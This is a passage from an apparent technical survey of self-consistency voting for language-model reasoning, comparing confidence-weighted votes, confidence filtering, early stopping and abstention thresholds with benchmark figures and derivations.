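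The savings also depend on tuning $T$. The researchers chose it separately for each model and type of score, using labelled questions from the same four benchmarks. With $T$ fixed at 1, the saving from P(True) shrank, so that 10 weighted votes matched 14.2 plain ones. With the 0-to-100 rating, the same setting made the weighted vote less accurate than the plain one, by 1.4 per cent with 10 samples and 2.6 per cent with 30.

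The two scores behave differently because their scales differ. P(True) lies between 0 and 1, so at $T=1$ no sample can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, and the result stays close to plain voting. On a scale from 0 to 100, a response rated 90 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one rated 80, so the vote works much like selecting the highest-confidence response, which also fell further behind plain voting as samples were added.

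### When perfect ranking changes nothing

Weighting votes by confidence may not change the winner, even if the confidence score ranks every correct sample above every incorrect one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five samples give the same wrong answer with a score of 1, and the fifth gives the correct answer with a score of 2. With the scores as weights, the wrong answer wins 4 to 2. If one of the wrong samples had the score of 2 instead, the same answer would win 5 to 1. The accuracy of a weighted vote is therefore a poor test of how well its scores rank samples.

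Highest-confidence selection would have found the correct answer here, and so would CISC with any $T$ below 0.72. The size of the weights matters as well as their order. On a question with two possible answers, let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct, and let $w_C$ and $w_W$ be the average weights of correct and wrong samples. A large weighted vote returns the correct answer if

$$p>\frac{w_W}{w_C+w_W}$$

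With equal weights, correct samples hold a majority when they make up more than half of the total. If each correct sample counts double, the threshold falls to one third, which is still above the one in five in the example.

When most samples are correct, weights that reliably favour correct samples would greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If each sample is correct with probability $p=0.6$, a five-sample majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. Counting every correct sample twice would raise that to 91 per cent, which would take more than 40 samples without weighting. Real confidence scores are far less reliable at identifying correct samples.

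### Filtering by the weakest part of a response

Averaging confidence over a whole response can hide the place where the reasoning went wrong. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which therefore measures confidence over shorter stretches. It computes self-certainty at each token from the 20 most probable tokens, then averages it over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The response's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest tenth of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence).

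Suppose the token confidence in a 20,000-token response is 15 everywhere except in one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where it is 8. The average over the whole response is 14.3, but the average over the lowest 2,048-token window is 8. According to Fu and colleagues, confidence often drops sharply where the model repeats phrases such as "wait" and "think again", and errors tend to follow.

DeepConf ranks the samples for each question by this score, keeps the top 90 or 10 per cent, and weights their votes by score. The researchers tested the lowest-window version with five open reasoning models on four mathematics competitions, and compared the best accuracy each method reached with up to 512 samples.

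| Samples kept | Average change from plain voting | Range over 20 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | +0.17 points | −0.21 to +0.73 |
| Top 10% | +1.22 points | −4.69 to +9.38 |

Keeping only the most confident 10 per cent of samples lowered accuracy in 8 of the 20 settings. The largest gain was with DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, and the largest loss was with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

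Nearly all of the average gain came from discarding samples. Over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, a plain vote with 512 samples averaged 83.0 per cent, and weighting the votes by confidence without discarding any also averaged 83.0. The raw scores are probably too similar for weighting to make much difference. With two possible answers, if correct samples had an average weight of 16 and wrong ones 15, the share of correct samples needed to win the vote would fall only from 50 to 48.4 per cent. CISC avoids this problem by using a tuned temperature to magnify small differences.

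The choice of window mattered less than the filter. Keeping the top 10 per cent of responses, ranked by confidence in their lowest-confidence window, gave an average accuracy of 84.4 per cent, compared with 83.9 when the filter used average confidence over the whole response. Filtering by tail confidence averaged 84.5. Filtering by the first tenth of each response lowered accuracy to 81.9, which fits the earlier finding that confidence in the opening tokens is a poor predictor of which answer is right.

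DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9 per cent accuracy on AIME 2025, using GPT-OSS-120B and keeping only the top 10 per cent of samples by tail confidence. The plain vote scored 97.0 per cent. On HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9 to 88.9 per cent, and filtering by average confidence lowered it to 80.3 per cent.

The lowest window confidence can only fall as a response gets longer, so a program can also use it to stop a response early. DeepConf first generates 16 complete responses to set a threshold, then stops any later response whose current window falls below it. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024 and a threshold set for the top 10 per cent, this cut the number of generated tokens by 57 per cent. The saving rose to 78 per cent when sampling also ended once an answer had 95 per cent of the weighted vote. Accuracy was 92.5 per cent, compared with 86.7 for a plain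 vote over 512 complete responses.

These filters did less well in a test with fewer samples and a smaller model. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, drew 128 samples per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested each method on 300 questions per benchmark:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU science and mathematics |
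|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Lowest tenth of windows, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Lowest tenth of windows, top 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |

Keeping the top 90 per cent of samples never changed the score by more than one question out of 300. Keeping the top 10 per cent lowered it everywhere, by 7 to 8 points on the multiple-choice MMLU questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to the smaller number of samples, since the filter leaves only about 13 votes instead of 51. That probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because a vote over 13 randomly chosen samples would normally be only slightly less accurate than one over 128. The size of the loss suggests that the filter kept a disproportionate share of wrong answers.

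### Votes weighted by rank

Rank-weighted voting avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the confidence scores. The program sorts the samples for a question from least to most confident and gives the sample in position $r$ a weight of $r^p$, where $p$ is an adjustable exponent. This is also called Borda voting, after an election rule that awards points by position on each ballot. An exponent of 0 gives a plain vote, and a very large one gives highest-confidence selection.

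For Henry's bike trip, with an exponent of 1, the answer 25 gets 27 points and the answer 40 gets 22, so the correct answer wins. It also wins with exponents of 2 and 3, but loses with 4. At an exponent of 1, even the most confident sample has less than twice the average weight, so a single outlier can do little harm. But a tiny difference in confidence counts as much as a large one. That loses information, because Taubenfeld and colleagues found with Gemma2-9B on MATH that the larger the difference in P(True) between two responses, the more often the higher-scored one was correct.

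A short calculation shows how much rank weighting can change. Let $q$ be the share of correct samples on a question with two possible answers, and $A$ the within-question discrimination. With an exponent of 1 and many samples, a sample's weight is proportional to the share of samples that it outscores. For correct samples this averages $(1-q)A+q/2$, and for wrong ones $q(1-A)+(1-q)/2$. The correct answer therefore wins if

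$$q(1-q)(2A-1)>\tfrac12-q$$

At a discrimination of 0.62, rank weighting corrects the vote only on questions where between 44 and 50 per cent of the samples are right. Few questions fall in this range, which helps explain why most measured gains are small. Even with a perfect confidence score, rank weighting would correct the vote only if at least 29 per cent of the samples were right.

Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on the same 256 responses per question from their five reasoning models:

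| Method | Average accuracy | Change from plain voting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 78.71% | – |
| Rank weights, self-certainty over the whole response | 79.63% | +0.92 |
| Rank weights, logit gap over the last 500 tokens | 79.71% | +1.01 |
| DeepConf, tail confidence, top 90% | 79.11% | +0.40 |
| DeepConf, tail confidence, top 10% | 79.29% | +0.58 |
| DeepConf, lowest tenth of windows, top 90% | 78.98% | +0.27 |
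| DeepConf, lowest tenth of windows, top 10% | 77.51% | −1.20 |

How a program uses a confidence score can matter more than which score it uses. Self-certainty did nearly 5 points worse than the plain vote when used to pick a single response, but almost a point better when used to weight the votes.

### Early confidence for the sample count, late confidence for the votes

Zhou and colleagues also built a method around their finding that the start of a response helps to identify hard questions, while the end is better for telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS) works in two steps:

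1. It generates complete responses until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has generated 256. Hard questions tend to produce fewer such responses, so they get more samples.
2. It ranks all the responses that contain an answer, including those below the threshold, by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens, and takes a rank-weighted vote with an exponent of 1.

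TACS was right 79.54 per cent of the time, compared with 78.71 per cent for a plain vote over 256 samples, and generated only 17.6 per cent as many tokens. The two steps contributed very differently to this result:

| Sampling | Vote | Accuracy | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 samples | Plain | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| TACS, 43.5 samples on average | Plain | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| TACS, 43.5 samples on average | Rank-weighted, last 500 tokens | 79.54% | 17.6% |
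| 256 samples | Plain | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 samples | Rank-weighted, last 500 tokens | 79.71% | 100% |

Most of the saving in tokens comes from the vote needing far fewer than 256 samples. A plain vote over 32 samples lost less than half a point and used even fewer tokens than TACS. The early rule added 0.17 points but used 40 per cent more tokens, and weighting the votes added another 1.10 points. The main results don't show whether the early rule is worth using, because they don't include a rank-weighted vote over a fixed 32 or 44 samples.

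The version of DeepConf that stops responses early and keeps the top 10 per cent also used 17.6 per cent of the tokens but did worse, with an accuracy of 76.89 per cent. The plain vote over 32 samples was more accurate and used fewer tokens.

The benefit of weighting varied between models. These results use the same 256 samples for both votes:

| Model | Within-question discrimination | Plain vote | Rank-weighted vote |
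|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 75.43% | 76.45% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 62.11% | 64.38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 79.63% | 81.31% |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.568 | 91.39% | 91.49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 84.98% | 84.94% |

The three models whose logit gap best separated right from wrong answers gained 1.0 to 2.3 points, and the other two gained almost nothing. Those two were also the most accurate to begin with, so they had fewer errors for the weights to correct.

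TACS needs some labelled questions to set a threshold for each model, and these thresholds range from 10 to 19. Zhou and colleagues set them on a separate competition. But they chose the logit gap and the end of the response after analysing the same three benchmarks they used to test the method, so the gain on new questions may be slightly smaller.

### Regenerating the end of a response

As the section on confidence scores noted, correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones when a model rewrites the end of a response. Prefix consistency uses this to weight votes, without needing token probabilities. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off each response after three quarters of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. If the new ending led to the same answer, that answer got a weight of 1. If it led to a different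 answer, both answers got a smaller weight ($\frac18$ in the most successful version). A correct answer can therefore receive votes even if it appeared in none of the original responses.

On the science problems in FrontierScience-Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B repeated an answer 66.0 per cent of the time when the answer was correct and 22.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

Iwase and colleagues prove when this is enough to fix a vote, for a question with one correct and one wrong answer. Let $p$ be the chance that an original response is correct, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the chances that a correct and a wrong answer come back. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so these pairs cancel out. Only the pairs that agree affect the result. Both endings are correct with probability $p\,r_C$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)\,r_W$, so with enough samples the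 correct answer wins if

$$p>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

At the rates for GPT-OSS-120B, the threshold is 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a plain vote. For Nemotron2-9B on the same benchmark, the rates were 45.0 per cent for correct answers and 37.5 per cent for wrong ones, giving a threshold of 45 per cent. The rates are averages over many questions, most with more than two possible answers. Correct answers came back less often on harder questions, while the rate for wrong answers changed little, so the method helps least on the questions that a plain vote is most likely to get wrong.

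Prefix consistency had the highest within-question discrimination of the scores tested in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Its advantage was largest for Ministral3-14B, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.76 and self-certainty scored between 0.32 and 0.41. A score below 0.5 means that wrong responses tended to have higher confidence than correct ones, so weighting votes by self-certainty would favour errors. The exceptions were Nemotron2-9B on three benchmarks, where P(True) was better, and GPT-OSS-120B on two, where DeepConf's tail confidence was better.

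The token counts cover all generated text, including the new endings. The target was 99 per cent of the way from single-sample accuracy to the highest accuracy the plain vote reached. The weighted vote reached this target with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the plain vote, and 21 times fewer in the best case.

That best case, GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, again owes much to the flatness of the voting curve. A single sample was right 33.8 per cent of the time, and the plain vote levelled off at 50.0 per cent. The plain vote needed 107,000 tokens per problem to achieve 90 per cent of that gain and 2.5 million to achieve 99 per cent, so adding about 1.5 points multiplied the token count by 23. At the 90 per cent target, the best method needed about half as many tokens as the plain vote.

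With Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, prefix consistency needed more tokens than the plain majority vote. Single samples were already right 90.2 per cent of the time and the vote levelled off at 96.7 per cent, so better weights could add little. Prefix consistency also requires a service that lets the user restart a response from the middle of its reasoning.

### Rising and falling confidence

Another approach looks at how confidence changes during a response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that confidence tends to rise more between the start and end of correct responses than of incorrect ones. They subtract the average token confidence over the first tenth of a response from that over the last tenth, which gives the gain $\Delta C$. If $\bar C$ is the average over the whole response, its score is

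$$s=\bar C+\beta\,\Delta C$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the gain counts. An answer's total is the average score $\bar s_a$ of the $n_a$ responses that gave it, multiplied by a power of their number:

$$n_a^{\alpha}\,\bar s_a$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the usual sum of weights. With $\alpha=0$ the number of votes doesn't matter, and this rule did worse than a single sample in the experiments with average self-certainty. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Having four times as many votes as a rival then counts for only twice as much, so the rival can still win if its average score is more than twice as high.

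They tested the method with 512 samples per question from four models on four mathematics competitions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 69.2% |
| DeepConf, tail confidence, top 10% | 72.9% |
| Confidence dynamics | 74.6% |
| Without the gain ($\beta=0$) | 70.0% |
| With full vote counts ($\alpha=1$) | 72.9% |
| Last tenth only, without subtracting the first | 70.2% |

Both parts of the method help: removing the gain lowered performance by 4.6 points, and restoring the full vote counts lowered it by 1.7. Subtracting the confidence at the start probably helps because it removes differences in style or vocabulary that run through a whole response. Excluding the symbols that mark the final answer made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't simply measure how predictable the formatting is.

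Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning causes the pattern. Correct responses to a question can begin in many ways but end with the same answer, so training reinforces the ending more consistently than the beginning. Their proof relies on simplified assumptions about how training changes the logits. They excluded Qwen3 models because those models' training controls entropy in a way that disrupts the pattern.

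The method also needs tuning for each model. The best $\beta$ was about 10 for two of the models and 3 for the others, and estimating it requires some questions with known answers. The researchers estimated it on one mathematics competition and applied it to the other three, which fairly tests whether the setting carries over between competitions, but not whether it carries over to other subjects.

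Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a response was correct, using only the confidence values of its last 2,048 tokens. Weighting votes by these predictions raised accuracy over the plain vote by 0.7 percentage points on GSM8K, 0.3 on MATH and 0.7 on MMLU. Each gain amounts to one or two more correct answers out of 300 questions, and the network was trained on labelled samples from 600 other questions.

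### Comparing gains across studies

The 5.4-point gain from confidence dynamics looks much larger than the 1.0 points from rank weighting, but the studies used different models, questions and numbers of samples. Four of them tested the same DeepConf filter, which keeps the top 10 per cent of samples by tail confidence, and its results show how much these differences matter:

| Study | Samples | Plain vote | With the filter | Change |
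|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 512 | 69.2% | 72.9% | +3.7 |
| Fu and colleagues | 512 | 83.0% | 84.5% | +1.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 256 | 78.7% | 79.3% | +0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 128 | 89.9% | 86.9% | −3.0 |

The filter had its best results in the study that reported the large gain from confidence dynamics, so those models and questions probably suited confidence-based methods in general. A fairer measure of confidence dynamics is its lead over the filter on the same samples, which was 1.7 points, or about 8 of the 480 combinations of model and problem.

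The confidence filter can raise or lower the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark. With GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, it lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 88.2 per cent in tests by Fu and colleagues, who set the model to high reasoning effort. It raised accuracy from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent in tests by Wang and colleagues, who turned that setting off.

The methods also differ in which settings the user must choose. CISC needs a temperature for each model and score, confidence dynamics needs a value of $\beta$ for each model, and TACS needs a threshold. Rank-weighted voting and prefix consistency can run with the same settings on every model, though rank weighting still depends on whether the model's confidence is informative. A user with no labelled questions can't check whether it is, and for a model like Ministral3-14B, which tends to be more confident in its wrong answers, a plain vote would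 be safer than one weighted by token probabilities.

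## How many samples to draw, and when agreement justifies stopping or abstaining

Each additional sample uses about as many tokens as the one before but is less likely to change the result. A program can save many tokens by stopping once one answer has a clear lead, and it can avoid some errors by returning no answer when the samples disagree. Neither step prevents the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which happens often on hard questions.

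### What each further vote buys

On a yes-or-no question, two extra votes can change the result of an odd-sized vote only if the winner leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other answer. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, going from $K$ votes to $K+2$ changes accuracy by

$$P_{K+2}-P_K=(2p-1)\binom{K}{(K+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(K+1)/2}$$

The table gives this gain in percentage points.

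| Votes | $p=60\%$ | $p=75\%$ | $p=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 to 7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 to 11 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 19 to 21 | 1.2 | 0.2 | less than 0.01 |

If each response takes 1,000 tokens, going from 9 votes to 11 uses about 100,000 tokens for each additional correct answer when $p$ is 60 per cent, and 3.4 million when it is 90 per cent. With a fixed number of votes, most tokens therefore go to easy questions that the first few samples have already settled.

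Strong models answer many benchmark questions correctly with a single response. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 responses per question. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.0 per cent with one response, 99.2 per cent with three and 99.6 per cent with fifteen. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA from 20 responses, or one of the 250 questions tested. Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful for problems a model already solves reliably.

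The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro look better as error rates. Drawing three responses removed three fifths of the errors, and drawing fifteen removed four fifths. Going from one response to three took about 170 additional runs per corrected answer, while going from three to fifteen took 3,000. Three responses could be worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences, but fifteen rarely would be.

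Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten responses and fell slightly with more than fifteen. Loo attributes the decline to occasional errors in the extra responses. A few errors can't overturn a large majority in a counted vote, but Loo had a second model read the responses and pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. That model may have done worse with more to read, as happened with universal self-consistency. The decline could also be chance, since there were so few questions.

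Voting can improve accuracy more on harder problems. Wang and colleagues, in their work on merging chains of reasoning, found a clear gap between pass@1 and pass@8 for two Qwen3 reasoning models on recent mathematics competitions. They suggest that voting helps most where this gap is large. But the gap is only an upper limit on the gain. Even on hard benchmarks, the gains soon level off, as they did after 32 votes in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

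### Stopping once one answer leads

Adaptive stopping draws samples one at a time and ends when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced a widely used version, Adaptive-Consistency, in 2023. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes its stopping rule, which works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 95 per cent, and a maximum number of samples, such as 40.
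2. Draw a sample and count its answer.
3. Take the number of votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$, and calculate the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited further samples.
4. Return the leader if this probability reaches the threshold or the samples run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The calculation in step 3 ignores all other answers. Let $\theta$ be the leader's true share of the votes that go to either of the top two. If every value of $\theta$ was equally likely before sampling, its distribution after the votes is $\text{Beta}(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)$, and the probability that the leader really is ahead is

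$$\Pr(\theta>\tfrac12)=\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{j=0}^{v_1}\binom{n}{j},\qquad n=v_1+v_2+1$$

Here is an invented run on the question about Henry's bike trip:

| Sample | Answer | Votes for leader | Votes for runner-up | Probability that the leader is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 81.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 89.1% |
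| 6 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 93.8% |
| 7 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 93.8% |
| 8 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 96.5% |

The program stops after eight samples instead of 40 and returns the answer 25. Four identical answers in a row would have been enough to stop. With the ten samples in the first section, where the answer 25 led the answer 40 by four votes to three, the probability would be only 64 per cent and the program would keep sampling.

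Stopping early can save many samples. Loo reports that Aggarwal and colleagues used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1 per cent in accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated adaptive stopping on stored samples from GPT-4.1 models. Stopping early used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the vote was wrong on 60.3 per cent of the questions, exactly as often as with all 50 samples.

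The probability in the table is less reliable than it looks. If two answers are equally likely, the first four samples agree one time in eight, and the program then stops at an apparent certainty of 97 per cent. Checking after every sample also makes the program more likely to stop on a lead that arose by chance.

Rules that guarantee a limit on this error need many more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a rule that accounts for repeated checking, but with an error limit of 5 per cent it can't stop before 53 samples, even if all of them agree. The experiments allowed only 20 samples per question, so this rule could never have stopped sampling early. They instead used a looser test that can stop after nine identical answers but doesn't correct for repeated checking.

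Guarantees also differ in what they certify. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes between a method that certifies that an answer has more than half the probability and CITE, which certifies only that an answer is the most likely one. The first method would never certify a correct answer that the model gives 30 per cent of the time, no matter how scattered the errors are. *CITE* (2026) requires the user to specify in advance which answer to test. *BARS* (2026) can return no winner when the samples are inconclusive.

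A simpler rule, also described in *BARS*, stops sampling when the last few answers are all the same. Other methods set the number of samples using token confidence, as TACS does, or agreement between temperatures, as the two-stage vote by Wu and colleagues does.

### A gate that saves samples but not accuracy

Stopping early could also raise accuracy if it ended sampling on the questions where voting over many samples lowers it. Bahuguna tested this on GPQA Diamond, where voting lowered accuracy on most questions. His agreement gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples.

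| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 32 samples | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Agreement gate | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Average samples used by the gate | 40.4 | 45.6 |
| Best number of samples for each question, chosen with the answer key | 48.6% | 44.0% |

The gate matched the 64-sample vote with about a third fewer samples. It was slightly more accurate than a plain 32-sample vote, which used even fewer samples. Bahuguna tried 22 combinations of gate size and threshold, and none was meaningfully better than always taking 64 votes. The last row of the table is somewhat too high, as noted earlier, but he estimates that ideal choices would still gain at least 10 points over a single sample.

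### Returning no answer

A system can also use vote share to decide whether to answer. If it requires a higher share, it answers fewer questions, but a larger proportion of its answers should be right. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues use three measures for this tradeoff. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, yield (also called coverage) is the share that receive any answer, and trust is the share of answers given that are correct.

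Suppose a model votes five times on each of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each vote has a 90 per cent chance of being correct on 60 of the questions, a 60 per cent chance on another 30, and a 20 per cent chance on the last 10.

| Votes required | Yield | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 of 5 | 75% | 65% | 87% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 38% | 91% |

Requiring unanimity removes most of the errors on the first 90 questions. About nine in ten of the remaining errors come from the 10 questions the model usually gets wrong. A stricter threshold mostly filters out uncertain answers and does little to remove confident mistakes.

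Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues describe questions with two numbers. Bewilderment, $\eta$, is the share of samples scattered over minor wrong answers. Deceptiveness, $\delta$, is the main wrong answer's share of the remaining samples. The probability that a sample is correct is $(1-\eta)(1-\delta)$, and a vote over very many samples picks the correct answer if $\delta$ is below one half. If 30 per cent of samples are correct, 20 per cent share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered, then $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.4. A large vote picks the correct answer here, but a system that requires half the votes would almost never return it. Thresholds therefore do the most harm on open-ended questions, where a correct answer can win with a small share.

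They tested thresholds on arithmetic and on medical records. A vote over 50 samples from Llama 3 70B, which had to answer without showing its work, gave no better accuracy than a single sample. But as the threshold rose, trust increased from 61 to 88 per cent on multiplication and from 48 to 65 per cent on longer expressions. The medical test used 500 reports by heart surgeons and anaesthetists, from which the smaller Llama 3 8B had to extract three facts:

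| Fact | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote | Trust, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping capacity of the left ventricle | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 74% | 93% |

On the last fact, the strict threshold cut the error rate among returned answers from 30 to 7 per cent. Someone would still have to read the reports where the system gave no answer.

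#### Choosing the threshold from an error target

A user often wants a limit on the error rate, not a particular vote share. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system called PriceCheck for this purpose. It takes an answer that a model has already given and runs checks that either agree or disagree with it. Some checks solve the problem again from the beginning, while others try to recover the answer from reconstructed reasoning or use the model's own confidence. The researchers measured how often each check agreed with correct and with wrong answers to MATH-500 problems:

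| Check | Agrees with correct answers | Agrees with wrong answers | New tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solution by an 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 |
| New solution by a 1.7B model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 4,801 |
| Recovering the answer from reconstructed reasoning, 8B | 70.1% | 10.8% | 1,034 |
| P(True) above a threshold | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 |
| Average log-probability above a threshold | 61.9% | 30.3% | 0 |

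Under one rule, the program keeps generating new solutions until either three agree with the answer, and it returns that answer, or three disagree, and it abstains. If every new solution were independent and had the rates in the first row, this rule would accept 94 per cent of correct answers and 0.6 per cent of wrong ones. Both figures are too optimistic, because real problems differ in difficulty and some repeatedly lead to the same mistake.

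PriceCheck tests 23 candidate rules on problems with known answers. It accepts a rule only if a binomial test shows that the error rate among returned answers is below the target. The test is strict because it corrects for the number of rules. With a target of 1.5 per cent, even a rule that makes no errors must return at least 406 answers to pass.

The researchers ran this procedure on 15 splits of the data and compared it with several other scores. The strongest of those scores came from a language model prompted to judge the answers. In the table, a split where no rule passed counts as zero coverage.

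| Error target | PriceCheck: coverage | PriceCheck: splits with a passing rule | Prompted judge: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.2% | 5 of 15 | 0% |
| 0.75% | 57.0% | 12 of 15 | 20.1% |
| 1.0% | 72.1% | 15 of 15 | 61.1% |
| 1.5% | 76.1% | 15 of 15 | 71.9% |
| 2.0% | 78.9% | 15 of 15 | 80.8% |

At the 1.5 per cent target, the error rate on new answers stayed below the limit in all 15 splits. But only 4.3 per cent of the original answers were wrong, so of the 24 answers withheld from every 100, at least 19 must have been correct. The result also depends partly on how the researchers chose their 23 rules. When they chose the rules again using separate problems each time, a rule passed in only 10 of 20 repeats.

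#### When agreement is no guide

Abstention worked well on MATH-500, where nearly all the answers were right. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna grouped the questions by the vote share of the winning answer:

| Vote share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: winner correct | Llama: questions | Llama: winner correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50 to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
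| 75 to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

If Qwen answered only the questions in the top group, it would be right about half the time, compared with 37 per cent overall. For Llama, the same threshold would exclude more than four fifths of the questions without making the remaining answers any more reliable. The differences between Llama's groups are small enough to be due to chance, so its vote share seems to be little or no help in predicting whether an answer is correct. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

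### Vote share or the probability of a single run

Vote share requires many samples, whereas token probabilities are available from one. If the probabilities from a single sample predict errors as well as vote share does, voting is unnecessary when the only goal is to decide when to abstain.

Much of the research on this question uses semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. The program groups sampled answers by meaning, usually with a separate language model, and calculates

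$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. The simplest version estimates $p(c)$ by the group's share of the samples. If all the samples agree, $H$ is 0. For Henry's bike trip, where the groups had four, three, two and one of the ten votes, it is 1.28. If the six votes against the winner had all been different, the vote share would still be 40 per cent but the entropy would rise to 1.75. Semantic entropy thus measures how scattered all the answers are, while vote share depends only on the winner.

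In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) compared semantic entropy over ten samples with the log-probability of one greedy response. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and one set of elementary mathematics problems. They compared the two scores by AUROC, which measures how well each score separates correct from incorrect answers to different questions.

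| Score | Responses needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the greedy response | 1 | 0.721 |
| Semantic entropy from vote counts | 10 | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised probabilities | 10 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, full probabilities | 10 | 0.690 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 10 | 0.677 |

The single greedy run did best in 13 of 18 comparisons, including 10 of the 12 where models answered in short phrases but only 3 of the 6 where they wrote full sentences. This score suits short answers because nearly every token belongs to the answer. In a long chain of reasoning, the sum over tokens would mostly reflect the length and predictability of the prose.

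In tests by Lee and colleagues on answers that came with full solutions, agreement between new solutions filtered out wrong answers far better than token probabilities did. Each method returned the same number of answers. Over all 15 splits, PriceCheck, which relied mainly on new solutions, returned 44 wrong answers, compared with 295 for the average log-probability and 372 for P(True).

A smaller comparison by Ding was inconclusive. On 50 GPQA questions, correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with vote share, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), but the uncertainty in these correlations was much larger than the differences between them.

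Which score is better also depends on the type of error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. They tested four models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA. These are the AUROCs for separating each type of error from correct answers, averaged over the models and datasets:

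| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the model's internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

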